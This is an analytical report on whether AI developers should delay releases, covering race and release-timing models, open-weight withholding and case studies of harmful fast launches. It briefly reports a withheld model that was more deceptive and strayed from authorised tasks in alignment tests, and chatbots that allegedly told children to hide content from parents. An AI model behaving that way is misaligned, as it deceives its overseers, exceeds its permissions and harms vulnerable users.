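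The tutor is the hardest case because letting people use it may be the only way to learn about the harm, and may also make the harm permanent.

All three economic models concern society's choice more than one company's. Acemoglu and Lensman study a technology spreading through a whole economy, so their 40-year figure doesn't apply to the clinic company's launch date. Gans also asks how widely society should adopt AI. Guerreiro and colleagues include a developer, but it has no competitors and their advice is for its regulator. In a real market, what one company learns from a trial can also protect its rivals' users, but the company has little reason to consider that benefit. A company that waits delays only its own product, so patients may face the same risk anyway if another firm sells the clinics a similar assistant in the meantime.

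## Does it help to wait when competitors do not?

A company's delay prevents less harm if its customers can buy a similar product from a competitor. If that competitor is less careful, the delay may even do harm. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development or release if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. According to *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs continued.

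Suppose a product would cause *h* injuries a month. During a delay, a share *s* of its customers use a rival's product, which would cause *k* injuries a month if it served all of them. The delay then prevents *h* − *sk* injuries a month. If the clinic assistant would miss ten emergencies a month and 80% of its clinics turn to an equally faulty rival, a month's delay prevents two missed emergencies instead of ten. If the rival's assistant would miss 15 when serving all the clinics, the delay adds two missed emergencies. Some clinics may also stay with the rival afterwards.

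This calculation takes the rival's behaviour as fixed. Race models examine whether one company's choice changes what the others do.

### Why firms race when they would rather not

Much of the work on this question starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each team can give up some safety to move faster, and the winner's caution determines the chance of disaster. More teams make disaster more likely. Disaster is also more likely when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows its lead is small takes bigger risks to keep it.

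*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms increases the share spent on speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

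The model also has a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two companies each choose whether to race to build a system. Whoever builds it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each company loses 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner earns 40. If both companies race, they are equally likely to win. The table shows one company's expected payoff.

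| | Rival races | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | −40 | −30 |
| Company stays out | −50 | 0 |

Both companies would prefer that neither raced. But a company that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, because it faces the same risk either way and racing gives it a chance of the prize.

A bigger catastrophe would not change that choice, because when the rival races (the first column), the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether the company races or stays out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect" and suggests private liability and sharing the prize as remedies. If the two companies split the 40 equally whoever won, a company facing a racing rival would get −40 whether it raced or stayed out, so it would have no reason to join. Liability is a less convincing remedy if the catastrophe would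 destroy the courts or the company that caused it.

The second column is more hopeful because a company that trusts its rival to stay out has no reason to race. An agreement could therefore last if each side could check on the other.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that the prize is very large, while Gan (2026) varies its size in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. The labs receive the rest of the industry's value regardless of who wins.

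| Prize as a share of the industry's value | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95%, the most the model allows | 81% |

The 75% in the middle row is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the other risks depend on it. The percentages are less credible than the general result that a larger prize for the winner makes every lab move faster and the industry more dangerous.

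### When to release

Qi's model is closer to an ordinary product launch. Two firms each choose a release date *t*. A firm earns

e^(−*rt*) × *v* × *s*

Here *r* is the discount rate, which makes later income worth less; *v* is the product's value to customers, which rises with development time; and *s* is the firm's market share, which is larger for whoever releases first.

In Qi's main example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market, and quality rises towards a maximum of 100%. At 0.38 units of time, when quality is only 32%, a firm earns the same by releasing as by letting its rival go first and releasing a much better product later. Before that date it prefers to wait, and after it neither firm can safely let the other release first.

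| | Release date | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, first gets 70% | 0.38 | 32% |
| Two firms, first gets 60% | 0.72 | 51% |
| Three firms, first gets 70% | 0.17 | 16% |
| One firm with no rival | 2.40 | 91% |
| Best date for society | 2.64 | 93% |

The second and third rows apply Qi's formulas to different inputs. A firm with no rival waits almost as long as would be best for society, even though it ignores harm to others. In this example, firms rush almost entirely because they fear finishing second.

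Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, but the formulas don't support that. If one firm releases at 0.38, the other earns 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and 0.15 by releasing at the same time. Under the model, then, one firm releases early and the other waits, and the firm that waits does better than Qi's conclusion implies. Qi also assumes that a better product is always less harmful. That is reasonable for a clinic assistant that misses fewer emergencies as it improves, but wrong for a model that becomes more dangerous as it gets better at finding software flaws.

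Qi's most surprising result is that a compulsory waiting period can lower a product's quality without delaying its release. Suppose a regulator requires each firm to announce that its product is finished, then wait 0.19 units of time before releasing it unchanged. The firms announce earlier to keep their place, so the product still appears at time 0.38, but with a quality of 17%. A minimum quality standard avoids this problem, as does a waiting period in which the firm can keep making repairs.

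### Do rivals slow down too?

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to slowing down leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The rivals' response is less helpful in Gan's model. If one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three had to make the same cut, it would fall to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves about 27% of the possible reduction. In this model, Kaplan's statement that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone is too strong, though most of the danger does remain.

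A lab's position in the race also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries, one of which is ahead. If both race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, the chance falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. But after 12 months, the follower would overtake the leader. A company with a lead can use that time for safety work, but one that is level with its rivals would fall behind as soon as it paused.

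These low figures assume that the danger ends once the first country finishes. If the second country's development remains dangerous until it finishes too, even a joint pause of 24 months leaves the risk at 79% instead of 7%.

### Withholding open weights

When a developer withholds a model's weights, its relevant rivals include every other source of a similar model. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) asks how long different groups would take to find a substitute. A state agency or a large criminal group could steal the weights, train a model on the original's outputs or use a foreign release, but volunteers who maintain free software usually can't.

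Commey gives each group a yearly rate λ at which it finds a substitute. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that the group still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). This chance also equals the group's gain at that point if the developer had published the weights at the start. In the main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders.

| Group | Average wait if the developer withholds the model | Has a substitute after one year | Would gain access through publication |
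|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers with no other source | No substitute | 0% | 100% |

Withholding therefore slows defenders more than sophisticated attackers whenever the attackers find substitutes faster. If defenders find them faster, withholding slows attackers more, as its supporters hope. For example, if λ is 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, withholding would leave 82% of attackers without access after a year, but only 22% of defenders.

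Withholding a model may still be right even when it mainly slows defenders. Publication helps petty fraudsters who had no other way to get the model (last row), and attackers may do more damage with it than defenders can use it to prevent.

Commey compares keeping control, publishing with safeguards, publishing almost without them, and giving selected defenders access before publication, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview before any wider release. The early-access policy works only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders do so at a rate μ and have τ years, the chance of success is

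μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. In the main example μ is 2.5 and the best head start is 1.72 years, which gives a 72% chance. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers quick (λ = 4), a full year succeeds only 11% of the time.

Early access was best in the main example, slightly ahead of publishing with safeguards. But when Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, publishing with safeguards was best in 44%, early access in 31% and keeping control in 18%. The inputs are assumptions, and the share for keeping control varied from 8% to 32% depending on how wide a range of them Commey allowed. The study is more useful as a list of what a developer should try to measure than as advice on what to do. Before withholding a model, a developer should at least name the attackers it expects to delay and check what else they could use.

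### Three products that companies held back

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022. It kept the model for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up competition in AI. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and those already public had narrowed.

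The delay did not prevent the race that Anthropic feared. It may have postponed the race by some months, or OpenAI may have followed its own timetable throughout. Anthropic lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot, but it survived and became one of the leading developers, which a company with less money might not have done.

On 29 March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which copies a person's voice from a 15-second recording. Because of the risk of impersonation, it gave the tool only to a small group of partners, and a year later it still had not released it to everyone. By then fraudsters could use other voice-cloning products, including one from ElevenLabs. Withholding the tool removed one possible source of fake voices, perhaps a very good one, but nobody knows how many frauds this prevented.

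In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost only weeks while its rivals were also releasing new models.

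Nobody can observe what would have happened in these cases without the delay. If no harm follows a postponed release, the product may have been safe all along. If a rival releases something similar, the delay may have sped up or slowed that release. Three well-known decisions by large or well-funded developers are also weak evidence of how often waiting ruins a small company, since a startup that waited and then closed is less likely to make the news.

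### Slowing down together

If one developer can achieve only part of the benefit by waiting, the obvious answer is for all of them to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had more than 1,300 signatures by September, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most capable models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

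Amodei set out possible legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Qi's warning about waiting periods would apply here only if developers could gain by beginning the wait with an unfinished model.

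Economists disagree about whether developers could slow down without a law. Gan thinks a voluntary promise would collapse. In the model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated risk by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, Gan's figures put the threshold for waiting alone at 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. The threshold for a rule that binds every lab is 0.25%, because no lab loses its place. But once the labs had slowed to the pace that is best for them jointly, each would gain by speeding up again.

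Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model it therefore doesn't slow the race, although better safety work could still lower the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful, because their two firms can watch each other and respond. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If either firm gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. The result depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

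- if λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace;
- if λ is between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, they may settle into either racing or a safe pace;
- if λ is higher still, a safe pace can last, and always racing no longer makes sense even against a rival that does.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, each firm keeps to the safe pace because it expects its rival to race if it doesn't. That threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress, since it can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information made races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and can't react to each other. Developers release new models every few months, so it seems more realistic to assume that they can react. That assumption strengthens the case for letting outsiders see what labs have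 built but not released.

Critics object that such rules would favour large companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. A large developer can afford audits and lawyers more easily than a new competitor, and a limit on speed makes it harder for the new competitor to catch up.

The models give this objection some support. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that having fewer firms can reduce the danger, and Qi reaches a similar conclusion, so a rule could make AI safer and protect incumbents at the same time. Bueno de Mesquita also points out that firms may want common rules because they relieve the pressure to cut safety, a motive that is neither purely public-spirited nor simply a wish to exclude rivals. None of these models measures what customers would lose if a few companies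 could charge more or ignore complaints. A law could limit the damage by exempting small developers, as California's SB 53 does from its strictest duties, and by having someone other than the incumbents set the tests.

### What a small company can change

All these proposals concern companies that train the most powerful models, so the clinic company would probably notice a slowdown only because its supplier's next model arrived later.

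The race models also describe the clinic company's position poorly. A reckless AGI developer could cause a catastrophe that harms its careful rivals too, but a missed emergency at a rival's clinic doesn't injure the clinic company's patients. Fixes the company makes during a delay protect its users every month after launch.

Delaying a release to fix faults can reduce total harm even if some customers leave for a rival. Suppose a company's assistant would miss ten emergencies a month across 50 clinics, and a four-week delay lets the engineers halve that rate. Meanwhile, ten clinics sign with a rival whose assistant misses emergencies at the original rate. The company's remaining 40 clinics then miss four emergencies a month and the rival's ten miss two, a total of six instead of ten. Even if the rival's assistant missed 50% more emergencies than the unrepaired one, the company would have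 to lose more than half its clinics before the delay did more harm than good.

The number of clinics the company would lose by waiting depends on how easily clinics can change supplier. Launching second matters little if rivals offer monthly contracts. But if rivals tie clinics in for three years, the company could lose much of its market by launching a few weeks late, and it would do better to launch at one clinic and sign contracts with the others for a later start.

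A private delay does not raise standards at other companies. The company could publish the failures it found and its test cases, with patients' details removed, so that other makers of clinic software could run the same tests cheaply. Nobody has measured whether small companies influence their rivals this way, and a rival that cares only about speed can ignore the tests.

Competitors will find it harder to ignore customers, whose requests also swayed managers in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. A clinic that has seen one company's test record can ask the next seller for one too. A company that waits can encourage this by writing its stop rules into the contract and giving each clinic the right to see the results. These terms also make its promise to wait more believable, because a founder would need the clinic's consent to break it.

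## What happened when young AI companies launched quickly?

When a product harms people soon after its launch, haste is the cause only if the company would have found and fixed the fault with more time. Critics usually blame haste, but the company may instead have chosen a design that would have done the same harm a year later, or left out a well-known, cheap safeguard. For example, four more weeks of testing would not put a nurse on duty if the clinic company had chosen to offer medical advice overnight without one.

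The five launches below are well documented. Four were by young, fairly small companies, and the fifth was by xAI, which was young but rich.

### ElevenLabs: a voice cloner open to anyone

Two friends who had worked at Google and Palantir founded ElevenLabs in 2022 to make realistic synthetic speech. The company announced a $2 million funding round and the public beta of its software on 23 January 2023, according to Futurism's *Series of Un4Chanate Events*. Nobody outside the company knows what misuse it tested for before the launch. ForkLog reported that any registered user could copy a voice by uploading a recording longer than one minute. The company didn't check whether the speaker had agreed.

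The first known misuse came six days later, on Sunday 29 January, when users of the forum 4chan posted clips of celebrities' voices reading out racist and violent material. Vice found imitations of Joe Rogan, Ben Shapiro and Emma Watson. The next day, ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" after a "crazy weekend", according to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023). Some 4chan users said the company had already banned them.

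According to International Business Times, ElevenLabs asked the public for suggestions and listed three of its own: requiring payment details or proof of identity, making users read out a set text in the voice they wanted to copy, or approving every request by hand. By Wednesday it had decided to stop free users from creating custom voices, release a tool for detecting AI-generated speech and ban accounts reported for harmful content, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). The company said most of the harmful clips came from free, anonymous accounts.

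These measures made casual abuse harder but didn't stop people who were willing to pay. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that faked President Biden's voice. GZERO Media reports that the audio came from ElevenLabs, which banned the account responsible and in February tightened its policy on impersonating public figures. We can't tell from one well-known failure in a year how many others the payment requirement prevented.

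The misuse did the company little lasting damage. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in the same month as the fake Biden calls. The harm fell on the people whose voices had been copied, who received none of that money. Economists worry about this kind of external harm.

### Stability AI: twelve days from researchers to everyone

Stability AI was about three years old when it released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. The company used a staged release. In August 2022 it announced "the first stage of the release" to researchers, who needed the company's approval to download the model's weights (Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*). Casper and colleagues found no mention of stages in the model's documentation, so a developer's technical papers can leave out steps it took.

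Stability AI first released Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The model lacked the filters that stopped OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. Less than two weeks later, on 22 August, Stability AI published the weights for everyone. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison saw this as the crucial difference from DALL-E: "they released the whole thing".

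The first documented misuse came before the public release. Somebody leaked the model, and 4chan users made nude images with it, ActuIA reported. The source of the leak isn't known, but it is hard to limit access to a model once a thousand people have their own copies. If the researchers had used the model on Stability AI's servers instead, the company could have kept the weights and closed the account of anyone who misused it.

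Stability AI included a safety classifier, a program that blocks offensive images, but anyone who downloaded the software could switch it off. The licence also banned harmful uses, but that ban is difficult to enforce against an anonymous person running a copy at home. Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive, defended the release by arguing that developers should trust the public with the technology instead of keeping it to themselves.

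In November 2022 the company published a second version, after filtering most nudity out of the training images. Some users complained that the pictures were worse, and the company loosened the filter for the next version. The filtering worked only for people who chose the newer models, because anyone could keep using the original.

### Character.AI: companions for teenagers

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI in November 2021. Its users talk to chatbots that play characters, most of them written by other users. The company opened the service to the public in September 2022, and in March 2023 investors valued it at more than $1 billion although it had no revenue, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

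The company has published little about its tests before that launch, but Shazeer openly explained why he hurried. In a September 2023 interview with the investment firm a16z, he argued that an AI friend could reach the market much sooner than an AI doctor because invented answers matter less in entertainment. This reasoning is sensible if false statements are the main danger, but it leaves out the harm that a user's attachment to the character might do.

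Megan Garcia later cited that interview in written testimony to the US Senate (Garcia (2025)). Her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI soon after he turned 14 in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024 Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that his mental health had declined soon after he started using the chatbots, and that they had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and contributed to his death.

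Character.AI said it was heartbroken by the death and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Constitution protects what its chatbots write. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of the claims continue. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish what caused the death.

Judge Anne Conway allowed Garcia to treat the app as a defective product only where her claims concerned its design, not the ideas its characters expressed. The harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Kentucky's attorney general made similar allegations in a separate lawsuit in January 2026, including that the company had no effective way to keep out children under 13 (Kentucky Attorney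 General).

The company's response came in steps:

- In October 2024 it announced a message that directs users to a suicide prevention line when they write certain phrases about harming themselves.
- In November 2025 it ended open-ended conversations for users under 18. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than its competitors' policies, according to Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.
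- In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case, and the court gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). They also agreed in principle to settle several other families' lawsuits, as Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported.

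The settlements mean that no court has decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths. The company introduced its limits on minors more than three years after the public launch. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, 40 attorneys general told the court that the limits were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). They also said chatbots had posed as licensed professionals, encouraged children to use illegal drugs and advised them to hide content from their parents (Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026)).

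According to the attorneys general, 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts belonged to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Some of these accounts may have been inactive, so the figure doesn't show how many children were still using the service.

On 2 December Character.ai announced that a buyer had offered more than $32 million for the platform, and that accounts of users under 18 would not transfer. Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. A court hearing on both sales was due on 7 and 8 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)).

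Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't show that unsafe products ruin companies, because we can't tell how much the lawsuits contributed. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai* (2026)), but it had also lost its founders and dozens of employees to Google in 2024, in a deal worth $2.7 billion. The bankruptcy does illustrate Shavell's point about limited assets, since two bids worth a little over $52 million would leave little for each claimant once divided among many injured families, the lawyers and the company's other creditors.

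### xAI: editing strangers' photographs

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. By the end of 2025 it had raised billions of dollars and owned the social network X, so it could easily afford to test its products. Its chatbot, Grok, answers users publicly on X. xAI let users create and edit images there for free, up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A user could reply to a photograph of a woman they didn't know and ask Grok to change her clothes.

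Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that, around the New Year, researchers counted thousands of sexualised images an hour that users had made with Grok without the consent of the people shown. DW describes a separate analysis of more than 20,000 Grok images. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% appeared to show minors.

xAI has not published the tests it ran before adding the feature, but it had received a warning. In August 2025 it had introduced a "Spicy" mode for sexualised material, and journalists soon showed that the mode would produce nude videos of a celebrity.

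On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still produced images for everyone else. Five days later, after objections from regulators in California and Europe, the company said it had blocked all users from editing images of real people into revealing clothing (Pakistan Today's *xAI puts limits on Grok image editing after concerns from California, Europe* (2026)). It also said it would prevent users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

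The second response was stronger, but it didn't fully work at first. The Verge reported, according to TechSpot, that people in Britain could still use free accounts on X's website and apps to digitally undress real women in photographs. Ofcom, the British media regulator, welcomed the restrictions and continued its investigation. Musk had invited users to try to break the moderation, which is a kind of red-teaming, but it would have been better to have testers do this before the launch, using photographs of people who had consented.

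### Lovable: apps with open databases

Lovable, a company in Stockholm, lets people build an app by describing it in ordinary language. It launched the product under that name in late 2024 and had only about 45 employees the following July. Anyone could sign up, build an app and put it on the internet.

Many of these apps store their users' details in an online database. Conventionally, an app sends each request to the company's own server, which checks what the user is allowed to see. In Lovable's usual design, code in the user's browser contacts the database directly, so the database has to do this check itself. It does so through row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each person can read or change. In a clinic's app, for example, a rule would let each patient read only her own appointments. Without that rule, a stranger could read every patient's appointments.

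Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, explains that many Lovable apps lacked secure database rules, so attackers could bypass the app and read personal data or insert false records. He dates the discovery of the flaw to 20 March 2025. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, and had a reason to publicise the flaw, but other people could check his finding. A scan of 1,645 apps found about 170 with exposed data, roughly one in ten. Nobody has established how many of the exposed databases criminals opened.

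Lovable disputes that the flaw was its own because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their app, according to the US government's vulnerability database (NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*). That argument would be stronger if the customers were programmers, but Lovable sells to people who can't write software, and few of them would know that the rules existed.

In April 2025 Lovable added a security scan. Palmer objected that it checked only whether an app had access rules, not whether they worked, so a customer could feel reassured while their data was still exposed. Lovable later said its security was improving but not yet good enough. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* reports that Lovable's default settings did improve, but that incorrect access rules were still the most common weakness in apps from AI builders. Pluto Security sells protection against such weaknesses.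 In April 2026 a different flaw, in Lovable's own platform, exposed chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects, according to an automatically written entry in the OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026). Lovable denied that a data breach had occurred.

### Haste, design or a missing safeguard?

The table separates the possible causes in each case. The entries are judgements, and those for Character.AI depend on allegations that no court has tested.

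| Product | What more time might have changed | Design choice that time alone would not change | Known and cheap safeguard that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs' voice cloner | A short trial with invited users could have tested controls | Copying any voice from a one-minute recording | Payment details, or a spoken statement of consent |
| Stable Diffusion | More attempts at misuse before publication | Publishing the weights | None that users could not remove |
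| Character.AI | Little, since the alleged harm took months to develop | Chatbots that form close relationships with children | A message about crisis help, and stricter limits for minors |
| Grok's image editing | Little, since xAI already had months of warning | Letting anyone alter a stranger's photograph in public | A block on undressing real people |
| Lovable's app builder | A day spent trying to read other people's data | Browsers that contact the database directly | Access rules that refuse strangers by default |

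Lovable is the company where haste was most plausibly a main cause. One engineer with the public key to a test app could have found the fault in an afternoon, and the company could then have changed the default for every new customer. Haste may also have been part of the cause at ElevenLabs, but testers would probably have told the founders something they could have guessed, since the software company Descript already made users of its voice cloner record a statement of consent. ElevenLabs announced its new restrictions within two days of admitting the misuse, which suggests that adding some of them earlier would have delayed the beta by days rather than months.

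This comparison is somewhat unfair to founders, because the payment requirement looks obvious now that we know what 4chan did. Before a launch, a founder faces dozens of possible misuses and has time to prevent only some of them. Requiring payment would also have excluded honest users who wanted to try the product before paying. But ElevenLabs could have kept its ready-made voices free and restricted only the ability to copy new ones, which is close to what it eventually did.

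For Stable Diffusion, the timing of the release mattered less than the decision to publish the weights. Another six months of testing would have revealed more misuses, and the company could have filtered the training images before the first version instead of the second, but it could not have stopped people from retraining their copies. Anyone who thinks the release was wrong should therefore object to publishing the weights at all. Some of this misuse comes with open models, and people who value them have to accept it.

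Character.AI is the hardest case to judge. Search engines had shown crisis messages for years, and the company could have included one at launch at little expense. Nobody can say whether it would have saved Setzer. The deeper objection is that a character that is always available and affectionate may harm a lonely 14-year-old even if every individual reply looks acceptable. A month of testing would be unlikely to reveal that, but an ethical review might have, if reviewers had asked whether children should use the product at all. In 2025, the company decided that children should not have open-ended conversations with it.

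Speed may still have contributed indirectly, because a founder who is rushing is less likely to ask what a known safeguard would cost. But the Grok case is evidence that haste is not the only reason safeguards are missing. xAI had money, staff and five months of public criticism, and it still added the block only after regulators complained. A delay would have helped these companies only if they had used it to add safeguards they had so far not chosen to add.

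### The launches nobody writes about

Some fast launches do no known serious harm. On 6 November 2023 OpenAI gave other companies access to a version of GPT-4 that could interpret pictures. Less than two weeks later tldraw, a small London company that makes an online whiteboard, released Make Real, which uses the model to turn a rough drawing of a web page into a working one. The tool spread quickly among software developers, and no serious injury, leak or large loss from it is known.

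Much of this is due to the product. The person who draws the page sees the result at once and can ignore a bad one. Make Real doesn't need medical records, and its mistakes rarely reach strangers. It is more like the office meeting notes described earlier than a clinic assistant. Someone could use it to design a fraudulent web page, as they could with many other tools.

Few people have heard of Make Real's safety record, because the absence of an accident isn't news. The other five cases are in this section because something went wrong and somebody recorded it. The same bias affects incident databases, which leave out launches where nothing happened. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns of sampling bias in its *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a collection that relies on voluntary reports.

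Most harmful launches could be fast ones even if speed had no effect on the risk. Suppose companies release 9,000 AI products quickly and 1,000 slowly, and 2% of each group cause serious harm. There would be 180 harmful fast launches and 20 harmful slow ones, so 90% of the harmful launches would be fast. If slow release halved the risk, there would be only ten harmful slow launches, and the share would rise to about 95%. Five cases are too few to distinguish 90% from 95%.

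The bias can also hide harm. The public learned about Lovable's exposed databases partly because a competitor's employee looked for them, and an equally careless company without such a rival might still have a good reputation.

Cases can show how a particular harm came about and whether the company could have prevented it. To estimate how much speed adds to the risk, researchers would have to choose a set of launches before knowing how they turned out, then look equally hard for harm in all of them.

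## Is there measured evidence that faster release causes more harm?

Studies of drug approvals and scientific races link hurried work to worse results, while studies of software find that frequent releases don't necessarily bring more bugs. The closest studies of AI products measure how well companies tested or protected them, not how fast they released them. A company can release quickly after thorough automated testing, or spend two years on a product and barely test it.

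### What a fair test needs

Researchers first need measures of haste and harm. They could measure haste by the time between the first working version and the full release, or by the share of planned tests that the company skipped. Either would be better than calendar time alone, since a medical device takes longer to build than a recipe app. Measures of harm could include recalls or serious failures.

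Researchers have to compare similar products with similar amounts of use. Suppose two clinic assistants each fail once in 10,000 exchanges. The one that was rushed out handles a million exchanges a month and fails 100 times, while the other handles 100,000 and fails ten times. Counting only failures would make rushed release look ten times as dangerous, although the two products are equally reliable.

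Companies that make risky products may test them for longer, so slow release could appear to cause harm that is due to the type of product.

### Why incident counts can't answer the question

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news reports in many languages, counted 435 incidents in January 2026.

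Neither count adjusts for how much people used AI. If, hypothetically, use doubled between 2024 and 2025, incidents per use fell by 22% even though the total rose.

The counts also depend on who collects them. The OECD's monitor recorded an average of 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, almost as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The database relies on human editors and covers English-language media best. Its totals for past years keep changing as editors add older cases.

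In a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in each of 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Heavier use, worse products or better record-keeping could each explain the rise.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to classify each incident in the same database by cause, type of harm and severity. Its staff have spot-checked the results but not yet completed a systematic validation. Even a perfect classification would not show how long each company had tested its product.

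### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are easier to study because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, including those that never failed. Nearly all the devices on the list reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which doesn't require the maker to test the device on patients first.

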